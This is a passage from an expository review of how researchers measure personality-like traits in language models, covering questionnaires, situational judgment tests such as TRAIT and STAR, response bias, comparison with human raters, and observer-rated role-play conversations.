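# Measuring Personality-Like Traits of Language Models with Role-Play Scenarios

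## What a trait profile is and how a scenario test produces one

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two models with roughly the same knowledge can still act differently. For example, one may warn a user against a risky investment that the other would help plan. Researchers have tried to measure such differences with tools from personality psychology, the field that studies how people differ from each other. Its central concept is the *trait*, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as honesty or risk tolerance. A *trait profile* is a model's scores on several traits, with one number for each trait.

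One way to get these numbers is to give the model a *scenario*, a description of a situation in which it must act, speak or advise, and then score its response.

### From a prompt to a profile

A researcher might send a model the following story. A plumber quoted Nadia 180 euros for a boiler repair, but his invoice is for 18. He has evidently dropped a zero, and Nadia is short of money this month. The model has to pick one of two options by letter and explain its choice: (A) Nadia rings the plumber and points out the mistake, or (B) she pays the invoice as it stands. A scenario like this, with a fixed set of actions, one of which expresses the trait being measured, is called a *situational judgment test*.

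One pass of a model through one scenario is a *run*. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the researcher repeats the run, say 20 times. The *trait-positive rate* is the share of responses in which the model chooses the action expressing the trait. If the model chooses A in 14 of the 20 responses, the rate is 0.70. This rate mainly reflects how the model handles Nadia's invoice, so the researcher writes nine more honesty scenarios (a dented rental car, a padded reference letter) and averages the ten rates, which might give 0.62. Scenarios for risk tolerance and trust might give 0.35 and 0.55. The model's profile is then 0.62, 0.35 and 0.55, provided that normalisation has put all the scores on a common scale.

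Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out this procedure on a large scale in *Your LLM, Your Style*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 3,200 scenarios for 20 behavioural patterns, including tidiness, financial risk-taking and modesty, with 40 scenarios per pattern in each of four formats. A program searched every reply for the chosen letter, computed the share of replies that matched the pattern's name, and averaged the four formats to give each model 20 numbers, one per pattern. The tested models were fairly small or old ones that anyone can download, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, so the figures may not carry over to current systems.

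Liu and colleagues required both options in their scenarios to be sensible and competent, each with a reason that makes it attractive. In their tidiness scenarios, for instance, one option is to impose order now and the other is to improvise later. In Nadia's scenario, by contrast, ringing the plumber is plainly the nicer thing to do, so a model that habitually gives the approved answer would choose it whatever its tendencies elsewhere.

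### Who acts, and what the researcher counts

The invoice scenario can give the model different roles. If a user writes that her plumber has undercharged her and asks whether to mention it, the model answers as itself, an assistant giving advice. If the story says "you open the invoice", the model describes what an unnamed person does. If the prompt opens with a *persona*, a description of a character such as "Nadia is 34, proud, and has never owed anyone a cent", the model plays that character. The model's *default behaviour* is what it does in a scenario without a persona. With a persona, the score reflects both the model and the character. A model that plays a swindler convincingly will get a low honesty score, even if its advice to real users is sound.

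The role affects a model's profile even without a persona. Liu and colleagues used four formats: a first-person choice, advice on everyday matters, advice on a task, and carrying out the task. They correlated the profiles that the same model produced in different formats, where 1 means that two profiles rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The two advice formats agreed well, at 0.89 on average, but first-person choices and task execution agreed only at 0.63.

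A researcher can record the model's response as a coded choice, the letter A or B, which is easy to collect and compare. The plumber forgot 162 euros, so the researcher could also ask how much of it Nadia hands over. A reply of 81 would score 0.5, a partial payment that a choice between two letters could not record. Or the model could write the telephone call in its own words, and a human reader or a *judge model*, a second language model that scores the response, could rate its honesty from 1 to 5. Free text allows for conduct that nobody foresaw, such as Nadia admitting the error and asking to pay in instalments, but the scorer's own leanings also affect the score. Liu and colleagues chose fixed options because free replies are hard to attribute. A kind answer may come from the trait in question or from a general habit of helpfulness.

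### Three kinds of evidence about a trait

Personality psychologists classify evidence by its source. Self-report is what people say about themselves, usually by agreeing or disagreeing with questionnaire statements. Ratings by others come from friends, teachers or trained observers. Observed behaviour is a record of what someone did. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) follow the psychologist David Funder in adding a fourth source, life outcomes, which are the records a person accumulates.

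These sources often disagree, even in humans. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Dang, King and Inzlicht, which reports correlations of only roughly 0 to 0.20 between self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait, in areas that include self-control and risk preference. At 0.20, one measure accounts for 4% of the variation in the other. Part of the reason is that the two methods call for different responses. *Same same, but different*, a study of cognitive-bias tasks in young adults, summarises Dang and colleagues as saying that a behavioural task records performance, such as reaction time, whereas a questionnaire asks people to reflect on their performance. A questionnaire also asks what someone typically does, while a task measures what they do on one occasion.

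So a weak correlation does not prove that the self-report is the faulty measure. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* compares methods among French pupils in low-income schools. The behavioural task predicted relevant outcomes worse than the questionnaires did, and teachers' ratings predicted them best. One observed act is a poor guide to a tendency, which is the main reason for writing ten honesty scenarios instead of one.

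Whether a model's answer to a scenario counts as behaviour is debatable. Liu and colleagues count it, since a language model acts only by producing text in response to a context. Zhao and colleagues look for behaviour in the logs of AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. Both positions seem reasonable, and how much they differ in practice probably depends on the role the model is given. A model that advises a user about an invoice is doing what people use it for, but one that writes what "you" would do is describing imaginary conduct, which is closer to self-report than the label "behaviour" suggests.

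### Reliability, validity and the questionnaire years

Reliability and validity are standards for every kind of evidence. *Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. If 20 new runs of Nadia's story again give about 0.70, the rate is reliable. *Validity* is how well the measurement captures the trait it is named after. The 0.70 could reflect honesty or a tendency to pick the first option on a list, and repeating the runs would not show which.

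Researchers first applied these standards to models using questionnaires written for people. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two tests of the "Big Five", the most widely used set of human traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One test had 300 statements and the other had 44. For each statement, the researchers recorded the rating, on a scale such as 1 to 5, that the model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer. Each prompt paired a statement with a short biography, for example of an animal-shelter worker who loves mushroom ravioli. The researchers combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, producing 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

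They then checked validity in three ways. Convergent validity requires that two tests of the same trait agree. Discriminant validity requires that a test agree clearly less with tests of other traits; the researchers wanted an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two sets of correlations. Criterion validity requires the expected links with other measures, such as a negative link between agreeableness and aggression. Instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests, did much better than models without it. The average correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.05 for PaLM 62B, a Google model without this training, 0.87 for the instruction-tuned version of the same size, and 0.90 for the best models.

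Those are high figures, but the 1,250 respondents were all one model playing different characters. The correlations show that a model can play an assigned character consistently across questionnaires, but they are much weaker evidence about its default behaviour. The criterion measures were also questionnaires, although in a further experiment, prompts that set a trait level changed the social media posts that models wrote. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), an article on the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Serapio-García warned that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and still act aggressively in real tasks.

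A later study goes further and asks whether questionnaire differences *between* models reflect traits at all. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-statement Big Five test to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The test mixes statements that point towards a trait ("I worry about things" for neuroticism) with reversed ones ("I keep my cool"). Meyer and colleagues describe the answer of respondent *i* to statement *j* as

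x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i the respondent's trait level, k_j is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one, b_i is a general pull towards high or low numbers, and ε_ij is noise. The trait pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions. The bias b_i pushes both the same way. Suppose that a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to "I worry about things" and also 4 to "I keep my cool". Half the difference between the two answers is 0, so the estimated trait sits at the midpoint, 3. Their average lies one point above the midpoint, so the estimated bias is +1. Anyone who scored only the first statement would have called this model anxious.

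Average answers to ordinary and reversed statements should therefore correlate negatively across respondents if traits drive the differences between them, and positively if response bias does. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in the human sample and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. It was weaker but still present in the more capable models. This kind of bias can make a test look highly reliable because it affects answers the same way each time.

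The two studies are compatible. Serapio-García and colleagues compared simulated characters within one model, while Meyer and colleagues compared models with each other, which is the purpose of a trait profile.

Researchers had other reasons to look beyond questionnaires. Scores shift with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, models sometimes refuse to answer, and a statement such as "I am the life of the party" has no obvious meaning for a program. A scenario such as Nadia's invoice avoids this last problem because the model can respond without having had the experiences the statement assumes. But scenarios can still produce response bias. In Liu and colleagues' scenarios, option A is always the riskier or looser conduct and option B the more careful one. Seven of their models chose A by default in an average of 21.3% of cases. That may reflect caution, or partly a preference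 for the letter B, and the fixed order makes it impossible to separate the two. A model that always chose B because of its letter would score as tidy, sincere and careful in every repetition. Swapping the letters in half of the scenarios would distinguish caution from a preference for the letter.

### What "trait" can mean for a model

Some researchers use the vocabulary of personality without its usual meaning. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) explicitly uses "psychological profile" as shorthand for patterns of questionnaire answers, and does not claim that the model has traits as humans do. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) are similarly modest. They give a formal definition that is behaviourist, meaning that it refers only to the model's inputs and outputs.

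Their starting point is a list of pairs, each made up of a context c and the model's response r. A trait measure m is any function that turns such a list into a score:

m((c₁, r₁), …, (cₙ, rₙ)) = s

For truthfulness, the score s might be the percentage of questions answered truthfully. The trait is this score, and a "character", or profile, is a collection of such scores. Even random answers produce some score, so Ward and colleagues also require consistency. They draw many samples of behaviour and compute the average squared distance of the resulting scores from s. The smaller that distance, the more consistently the model exhibits the trait. In one experiment they drew 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to LGBTQ people, scored the share of hostile answers, and repeated the draw 100 times. GPT-4's scores were lower and less spread out than those of the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.

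They also asked how traits change during a conversation. A trait is *stationary* if earlier exchanges leave it unchanged and *reflective* if the model imitates the behavior in those exchanges. When the context already contained sets of harmful or harmless answers, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers stayed about the same, while the older model davinci followed the examples. GPT-4's truthfulness was less robust, and its answers became less truthful after a long series of untruthful examples.

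The obvious objection is that a score of this kind is a long way from what psychologists mean by personality. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, list six characteristics that define human personality traits and review how far models' answers to Big Five tests show them:

- Traits are internal factors. Some studies report coherent response patterns, while others find that scores vary with the test format, as they would if the answers merely reflected word probabilities.
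- They are stable over time. The evidence is thin, and one of the few studies to test the point found limited stability.
- They are consistent over situations. Here the findings are the least favourable to models, because scores move with the prompt, the persona and the conversation partner.
- They distinguish individuals. Most models give similar, socially desirable answers, with high agreeableness and low neuroticism.
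- They influence and predict behaviour. Results conflict.
- They summarise a person's behaviour aptly. Zierahn and colleagues think it highly implausible that categories made for humans do this for models.

They conclude that models fully meet none of the six. This is persuasive for Big Five questionnaires, and Meyer and colleagues' results considerably strengthen the fourth point. The conclusion applies only partly to scenario tests, since nearly all the evidence concerns questionnaires. Zierahn and colleagues also allow that models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions, and call for tests of stability and of consistency across situations, all of which Ward and colleagues could accept.

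The third point may also hold models to a stricter standard than people. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes a study of Reddit posts in which 72–74% of the variation in trait-related behaviour, including measurement noise, was within the same person from one moment to the next. Whole Trait Theory, an account from personality psychology, accordingly treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. An honest person sometimes keeps quiet about an invoice, but her honesty is still a trait because the level around which she varies stays stable and differs from other people's.

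With the behaviourist definition, a researcher can measure how often a model picks the honest option in a given set of scenarios, compare that rate with another model's, and check whether an update has changed it. The researcher can't infer the cause from the rate, because a model gets the same score whether it chooses the telephone call out of something like honesty, out of caution, or because the story resembles many others in its training data. To learn more about the cause, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) treats the "person" in a model as an internal representation that trait-related text activates and that shifts the model's answers when researchers alter it.

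Ward and colleagues' consistency condition also leaves a gap. It concerns repeated samples from the same pool of contexts, so a score can be steady without describing a tendency that holds across situations. For example, a model might always correct mistakes made by tradesmen and never correct those made by insurance companies. If the pool has equal numbers of both, the model's honesty score will stay close to 0.5 across repeated large samples.

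A trait claim therefore needs a harder test of whether the score holds when the situation changes. In the scenario about Nadia's invoice, this means replacing the plumber with an insurer, the story with a request for advice, or one persona with another. The exact rate may change, as it does in people. But if the models' ranking changes too, the score reflects the scenario more than the model.

Results so far are mixed. When Liu and colleagues randomly split the scenarios of one format into halves, a model's two profiles correlated at 0.933. Between formats, the average correlation fell to 0.76, and individual pairs ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranks nine models on 11 traits in five contexts of use. Agreement between the rankings, where 1 means the same order in every context, averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. Zhao and colleagues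 extracted 318 features of conduct and language from agents' logs and kept only those that were stable within a task, distinguished between models, and ordered the models similarly across tasks. The last condition required an average correlation of only 0.3 between tasks. Only 79 features met all three conditions.

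## Questionnaire statements turned into situations

Psychologists have spent decades selecting questionnaire statements that capture a trait. By turning each statement into a situation, researchers can use that work without asking models to describe themselves, which is the part of a questionnaire that suits models worst. TRAIT (2024) and STAR (2026) both take this approach. TRAIT makes the model choose between lettered options, while STAR lets it reply in words and compares its choices with those of people who read the same scenarios.

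### TRAIT, the earlier design

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) starts from 71 statements, 44 from the Big Five Inventory and 27 from the Short Dark Triad, a test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For each description, the researchers drew 20 random situations from ATOMIC10×, a database of 6.45 million pieces of everyday knowledge (for instance, that people want to avoid each other after an argument). GPT-4 picked the five most relevant situations and wrote a scenario around each, which gives 8,000 items. Each item has four options, two typical of people high on the trait and two typical of people low on it.

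In one example, the statement "I'm outgoing and sociable" was first turned into a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones, and then into a scenario. The scenario describes someone who walks to clear their mind and knows that bringing friends would make the walks social instead of peaceful. The options indicating a high level of the trait are to keep the walks social or to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. Those indicating a low level are to walk alone or to take up a quiet hobby.

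Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with older tests on four measures of quality. They define content validity as how evenly the items cover the facets of a trait, such as anxiety and vulnerability within neuroticism. To measure internal validity, they told a model that it was an assistant with, for example, high extraversion, and counted how often its score moved in the instructed direction. The refusal rate is the share of items that a model declines to answer. To measure reliability, they counted how many answers changed when they altered the instructions, reversed the options or paraphrased the question, so a lower figure is better. The table gives the averages over eight models for the Big Five tests. Anthropic-Eval is a set of 8,000 yes-or-no statements written by a language model.

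| Measure (%) | Big Five Inventory | IPIP-NEO (300 statements) | Anthropic-Eval | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness of facets | – | – | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Score moves as instructed | 45.0 | 40.0 | 62.5 | 77.5 |
| Refusals, free answers | 53.9 | 49.5 | 41.7 | 3.1 |
| Refusals, multiple choice | 30.8 | 28.1 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Answers changed by new instructions | 37.2 | 44.5 | 27.2 | 31.6 |
| Answers changed by option order | 62.0 | 62.3 | 36.7 | 33.5 |
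| Answers changed by paraphrase | 22.9 | 24.5 | 27.1 | 24.5 |

The clearest gain is fewer refusals. Models that declined about half of the human questionnaire statements answered nearly all the scenarios. The gain in reliability is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic-Eval, which still relies on self-description, does almost as well on average (30.3 against 29.8). A third of the TRAIT answers still changed when the options were reordered. Lee and colleagues therefore scored each item in two arrangements and averaged the probabilities that the model assigned to the option letters, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed. The figures for internal validity concern assigned characters, so they are weak evidence of how models behave by default.

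The main findings concern older models that have long since been replaced. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet scored 86 and 87 out of 100 on agreeableness and at most 11 on the three dark traits. Models with alignment tuning, the extra training that makes a model helpful and harmless, averaged 78.3 on agreeableness, against 66.7 for models without it. They were also more conscientious (91.0 against 81.7) and much less extraverted (32.8 against 46.9). In one family of models, where the researchers could separate two stages of this training, learning to follow instructions raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered extraversion by the same amount. Later training on people's preferences changed no trait by more than 2.7 points. Prompts could push the models towards most traits but worked less well for high psychopathy and high neuroticism.

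Lee and colleagues also compared the five scenarios that share a description. For agreeableness, the models gave the same kind of answer in all five scenarios for 11.7% of descriptions and split three to two for 51.9%. Five coin tosses would split that way 62.5% of the time, so the details of the story strongly affected the models' answers. For narcissism, all five answers matched for 61.2% of descriptions, probably because aligned models reject nearly every narcissistic option whatever the story.

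These scores are hard to interpret without human answers to the same items. If most people would choose the agreeable option 95% of the time, a model that scores 86 is rather disagreeable by human standards.

### How STAR turns a statement into a test

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected those human answers in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. The researchers, from Google Research, the Hebrew University and Cambridge, chose four traits related to emotional intelligence: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They gathered 332 statements from twelve public questionnaires and kept 260 after removing duplicates and filler questions.

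One of the 260 questionnaire statements, "When I am upset at someone, I try to 'put myself in his ...", is about empathy. Gemini 3 Pro tried to reword each statement as advice, and the researchers checked every result. This one became advice that a person who is upset at someone should try to put themselves in the other's shoes for a while. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, a model might apply the original statement to either the tired user or the struggling friend. The new wording makes clear that the user should consider the friend.

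Many questionnaire statements can't be turned into advice. The researchers dropped statements about reflexes (sweating when anxious), abilities (telling when people lie) and things that merely happen to a person (being taken advantage of), which left 155 of the 260 statements, about 60%. This filter keeps statements about what people can decide to do, so empathy in STAR is mostly a policy of taking others into account. The ability to read others' feelings, which human questionnaires also cover, is largely missing.

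Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, 2,480 in all. Each is a user's request for advice, at most four sentences long, that ends in a question and never mentions the statement. For the statement about putting oneself in other people's shoes, one user writes that his sister has missed the deadline for repaying 500 dollars. He needs the money for a date, but she has just lost her job, and he asks whether to request it now or give her more time. Giving her more time supports the statement, and asking now opposes it. Some statements describe the reverse of the trait being measured, such as a statement about thinking before acting in a scale for impulsiveness. For these, the action that opposes the statement is trait-positive.

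The researchers wanted both easy and hard cases, so they instructed Gemini to make the supporting action preferable in some scenarios, make the opposing action preferable in others, and leave the choice open in the rest. They used these categories only to guide the writing, and human raters later supplied the actual answers.

Three annotators checked that every scenario posed a real dilemma, that the two actions pointed in opposite directions, and that the action labelled as supporting the statement did support it. A scenario was removed if any annotator objected, which left 2,262. To test whether the annotators were paying attention, Taubenfeld and colleagues attached the wrong statements to 100 scenarios. The rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%, and the mismatched pairs that passed happened to make sense.

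The figure of 23,000 scenarios in the current version's abstract is about ten times too high. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 scenarios, for a total of 22,620 judgements, so the figure is the rounded number of human annotations. The first version, from February 2026, had 161 statements and 2,357 scenarios.

A pool of 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, made the judgements. They chose which of two actions they thought preferable overall, or marked the two as about the same, which they did in 7% of cases. Because the instructions did not ask what they would do in the user's place, STAR's human answers are opinions about someone else's dilemma. This makes them comparable to a model's advice but a weaker guide to how people behave.

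The model gets the message about the sister with three added instructions: reply in no more than two sentences, recommend exactly one of the two actions, and don't avoid the choice. The researchers collect 20 replies per scenario. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, classifies each reply by which action it recommends, if either. The researchers left out the 4% of replies that the judge could not classify. They checked 100 of its classifications by hand and found no mistakes. A judge with an error rate of 3% would pass such a check only about one time in 20, so misclassified replies are unlikely to explain the main results. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and were among those tested. Any advantage this gives them probably comes from the scenario writing rather than the judging, since matching a two-sentence recommendation to one of two actions is a simple task.

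### Three measures, with examples

STAR's basic quantity is again the trait-positive rate, written TPR(s) for a scenario s. For people, the ten votes take the place of the responses, and a neutral vote counts as half a vote for each action. Suppose that three people would give the sister more time, five would ask for the money and two are neutral. The human rate is (3 + 1) / 10 = 0.40. If the model recommends more time in 18 of its 20 replies, its rate is 0.90. The distributional gap is the distance between the two:

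gap(s) = |TPR_human(s) − TPR_model(s)| = |0.40 − 0.90| = 0.50

A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of 0.50 on every evenly split scenario, whichever action it prefers. The gap therefore shows that a model differs from people, but not in which direction.

Directional alignment only requires the model to lean the same way as people:

DA(s) = 1 if TPR_human(s) and TPR_model(s) are on the same side of 0.5, otherwise 0

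Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate directional alignment by averaging a model's scores, each 0 or 1, over scenarios in which the human rate is at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. In one of these, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does asks whether to admit the fear or hide it, and 90% of people recommend hiding it. A model that recommends hiding it in 12 of 20 replies has a rate of 0.60 and scores 1, even though its rate is 0.30 below the human rate. A model that recommends hiding it in 6 of 20 replies scores 0. A model that scores 1 on four such scenarios and 0 on a fifth has a directional alignment of 80%.

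A model's trait profile can match the human average even when the model shows the trait in different situations than people do, and these measures can reveal the difference. For example, if people split evenly on each of two scenarios, a model that always chooses the empathic action in one and never in the other has an average rate of 0.50, the same as people, although its gap is at the maximum in both.

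### What the 25 models did

The tested models ranged from leading systems of late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to very small ones such as Gemma 3 1B. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured agreement on a scenario as the share of answers on the more popular side, max(TPR, 1 − TPR). Where people split evenly, agreement among a model's 20 replies was still over 91%.

The researchers call this overconfidence, but 20 replies from one model are not comparable to replies from 20 people, because someone who thinks the sister deserves more time would presumably say so every time. The current version of the study makes a fairer comparison between ten people and ten models, using one randomly drawn reply from one model in each of ten series. Agreement among the models was at least 83%, even on the scenarios that divided people. This measure is the share of replies in the larger group, so ten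 coin tosses would average about 62%. Results were similar with only one model per developer, so near-copies from the same company don't explain the agreement.

A scenario can't do much to distinguish models if they mostly recommend the same action, but their profiles do differ. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Google Research's summary of the study, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) report that the direction in which models lean on divided scenarios varies substantially, even between leading systems. These differences are compatible with broad agreement, because if eight of ten models agree on a typical scenario and the two dissenters are often the same ones, the averages will still separate those two from the rest.

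Where people largely agreed, model size made a big difference. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) often did little better than chance at matching the majority. Large models matched it almost every time when all ten people agreed. When agreement was between 80% and 90%, even leading models had match rates only in the low to mid 80% range, and some went against people in 15–20% of cases.

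In the layoffs scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting the fear because vulnerability builds trust. Another user, whose office avoids conflict, wanted to confront a colleague who was spreading lies about the user's work. Of the people asked, 80% would confront the colleague at once, but Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go. In a third scenario, the user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and had checked neither work schedule nor savings. All the people asked recommended waiting, but Grok 4 wrote "Book the trip now".

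The Iceland reply looks like plainly bad advice. The layoffs case is less clear, since a manager could reasonably admit some fear. Some of the disagreement with people may also be noise. If a population were evenly divided over a scenario, about one in nine panels of ten people would still split at least eight to two, and STAR would count that as consensus. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose the 80% threshold to guard against such accidents, but with ten votes per scenario it only partly works.

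It is also debatable whether a model should reproduce human disagreement at all. A user who asks about his sister gains little from advice that depends on chance. Taubenfeld and colleagues think reproducing disagreement matters most in social simulations and synthetic data, where a model represents a whole population. For a chatbot that knows little about its user, they consider it more important to follow a clear human consensus.

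Human answers give the scores in a trait profile a reference point, even if nobody wants models to imitate people. Over all scenarios, people chose the trait-positive action about 49% of the time for assertiveness and about 42% for empathy and impulsiveness. A model that scored 0.50 on all three would be about as assertive as the raters and somewhat more empathic and impulsive. Gemini wrote many scenarios to make one action preferable, so only the difference between the model and people on the same scenarios is informative, and the 42% doesn't mean that people lack empathy. Subtracting the human rate is one way to put unequal scenarios on a common scale, alongside z-scores and other forms of normalisation.

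That reference point depends on who the raters are. Support for the traits varied little with nationality, age or gender. The youngest group, for example, chose the empathic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% to 42% in the older groups. But too few raters came from outside the United States and Britain to tell whether people elsewhere would give the sister more time.

### The comparison with self-report

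Every STAR scenario comes from a known statement, so the researchers could directly compare a model's self-report with its behaviour. They asked each model to rate its agreement with the reworded statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They could then compare a model's rating of the statement about other people's shoes with the advice it gave about the sister and in the other scenarios written from that statement.

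The researchers used only scenarios on which human agreement was below 70%. When a norm is clear, a model may follow it regardless of its general tendency. For example, it might endorse seeing the other person's side but advise against it when that person's view is harmful. Removing the obvious cases should make the model's answers depend more on its own tendencies.

Every model rated itself below 4 on impulsiveness, yet most chose the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. The ratings also often failed to predict how models ranked on a trait. When the researchers restored the high-consensus scenarios, the relationship became even weaker. They also tested whether each model acted more in line with the statements it endorsed more strongly. For several traits the trend was negative, which they interpret as the lack of a predictive relationship rather than a stable reversal.

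The mismatch on impulsiveness is less damning than it looks. A model can sincerely recommend thinking before acting and still favour quick action in a case where people are evenly divided. In such a case, other details might outweigh the general principle, and the questionnaire statement includes none of them. A cautious person might well score near 50% on the same scenarios.

The failure to predict the ranking is harder to dismiss. If self-report captured the trait, models that rated themselves more impulsive should at least choose the impulsive action more often than the others. A human comparison would still help, but Taubenfeld and colleagues asked people for their preferred actions, not for self-ratings, so the study can't show whether people's questionnaire answers would have predicted their choices any better. The review by Dang and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they would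 have.

### Forcing a choice and scoring advice

STAR's added instructions change the models' behaviour. In early trials without them, models wrote long lists of considerations and usually concluded that either action could be right. Taubenfeld and colleagues argue that such replies often hide a preference, which any user could elicit by asking for a clear answer. Scoring the unrestricted replies would have produced little signal, since most recommend neither action.

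That is a good reason to force a choice when the aim is to find out which way a model leans, but it is a weaker basis for calling the model overconfident. Under these instructions, a model can express doubt only by changing its answer from one reply to the next. A model that would normally tell the brother that both choices are defensible, with a slight preference for patience, may recommend patience 20 times out of 20. The people, unlike the models, had a neutral option. Leaving out the neutral votes did not change the main conclusions, but the remaining votes don't record whether a person found the choice close. The researchers acknowledge that a good reply should mention the merits of the other side, and they leave the measurement of such hedging to later work. How often a model hedges when allowed to might also be a trait worth measuring.

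The second choice is to score advice. A chatbot's advice can have real consequences, but the traits it shows can differ from those in the model's own conduct. A model that tells the user to confront the lying colleague scores as assertive, but it might give way as soon as a user contradicts it, and STAR would not measure that. Likewise, Grok 4's advice on the Iceland trip doesn't show that an agent running on Grok 4 would buy tickets before checking a calendar.

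In the exam example, STAR would score a model as low in empathy for telling the tired user to sleep, because the friend goes without help, even though the advice is considerate towards the user. A model could earn a high empathy score by constantly asking users to put others first.

Liu and colleagues found that models' profiles changed with the format, so STAR's scores are best read as tendencies in the advice models give. Any claim about what a model would do itself needs a separate test.

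### Can a scenario be neutral?

The scenario about the sister works because both answers are respectable. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, published detailed rules for writing such scenarios. They were looking for traits in the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, and asked it to respond as characters at opposite ends of a scale, such as joyful and miserable. They needed situations in which those characters would act differently and the story itself did not favour either. Their rules for the scenario writer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, were roughly these:

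- People high and low on the trait must act differently because they have different priorities. It isn't enough that they read the situation differently.
- The difference must not be explainable by another trait.
- The scenario must not signal the trait. Readers should not naturally describe it as being "about" either end of the scale, and it should not open with phrases such as "You notice that" or "You feel".
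- Neither response may be the easier choice. This rules out cases where one response is more ethical, seems more competent, fits a familiar social role better, or is what most people would do.
- The text is two to four sentences in the present tense, addressed to "you", and contains everything needed to respond.

TRAIT's walking scenario would fail on signalling because it explicitly contrasts social walks with peaceful ones. The STAR researchers deliberately broke the rule about the easier choice in many of their scenarios because they wanted some cases with a clear human consensus.

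Even with these rules and a second model to check each scenario, Geng and colleagues could not remove the moral difference from 54 of the 402 scales with valid scenarios. When told only which trait to show, Qwen produced too few clear examples of the harmful end on 18 of those 54 scales. Naming a fictional character known for the trait solved the problem. The moral difference therefore affected what the model wrote even under direct instruction. The effect is probably at least as strong in a test of default behaviour, where the model is not asked to play a character who behaves badly.

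Honesty is hard to isolate in a single scenario. Nadia's invoice breaks the rule about the easier choice because telling the plumber is clearly more ethical. If the plumber still owed her 162 euros from an earlier job and had ignored her reminders, keeping quiet would be easier to defend. But a model that recommended it might be acting on a sense of fairness, so another trait could explain the difference. The same problem arises when the reason for silence is kindness to a friend or loyalty to a colleague. The honest option is too easy to choose when self-interest is the only reason to lie, but with a better reason, the scenario measures how the model weighs honesty against another value. A set of scenarios with different competing values, such as kindness in some and fairness in others, could show whether the model still tends to choose the honest option whichever value competes with it.

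Altruism comes closer to meeting the rules. It is a willingness to give up something of one's own to help others, so self-interest naturally opposes it and the scenario needs no second virtue. The writer can also adjust how much the helper must give up. Refusing a neighbour ten minutes of help looks mean, but most people would accept refusing a whole weekend, and they would disagree about some request in between. Helping may still be the nicer-looking answer, especially for a model trained to be helpful, but refusing that request is no longer a fault.

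STAR's method offers a way to find that point. A researcher can show the scenario to people and keep it if their answers split evenly, instead of asking a judge model whether two responses are equally acceptable. An even split is better evidence than a language model's opinion that neither answer is obvious, but it doesn't reveal people's reasons. Five people might tell the plumber out of honesty and five keep quiet out of fairness, and the invoice scenario would pass as a balanced test of honesty. To catch this, the researcher would also have to ask people why they chose their answers.

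## Role-played conversations rated by observers

TRAIT and STAR end after a single reply, so they can't measure how a model behaves once someone answers back. Suppose Nadia rings the plumber and he snaps that she must have noticed the mistake weeks ago. She might apologise, defend herself or hang up, and her tone may change as the call goes on. To test this, researchers let the model talk to a second character, usually played by another model, and then have someone rate the conversation.

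### From a random profile to a rating

Psychologists use informant reports, in which a person's friends, relatives and colleagues rate their personality. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) adapts this method to language models. Models called *observers* talk to the model under test, called the *subject*, and then rate its personality.

Each subject gets a common American name, a gender, an age between 15 and 80, and a level from 1 to 6 on each of the Big Five traits. The researchers turn the levels into adjectives, so a subject with extraversion level 2 might be told it is "timid, silent, unsociable". Observers get a name, age and gender but no personality.

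A separate model call takes both basic profiles and generates a relationship of a given type (family, friendship or work), then five everyday scenarios for the pair. Each scenario has to be concrete enough to reveal the subject's personality, but it must not presume anything about that personality. The call never receives the subject's trait levels, so it can't tailor the scenarios to them.

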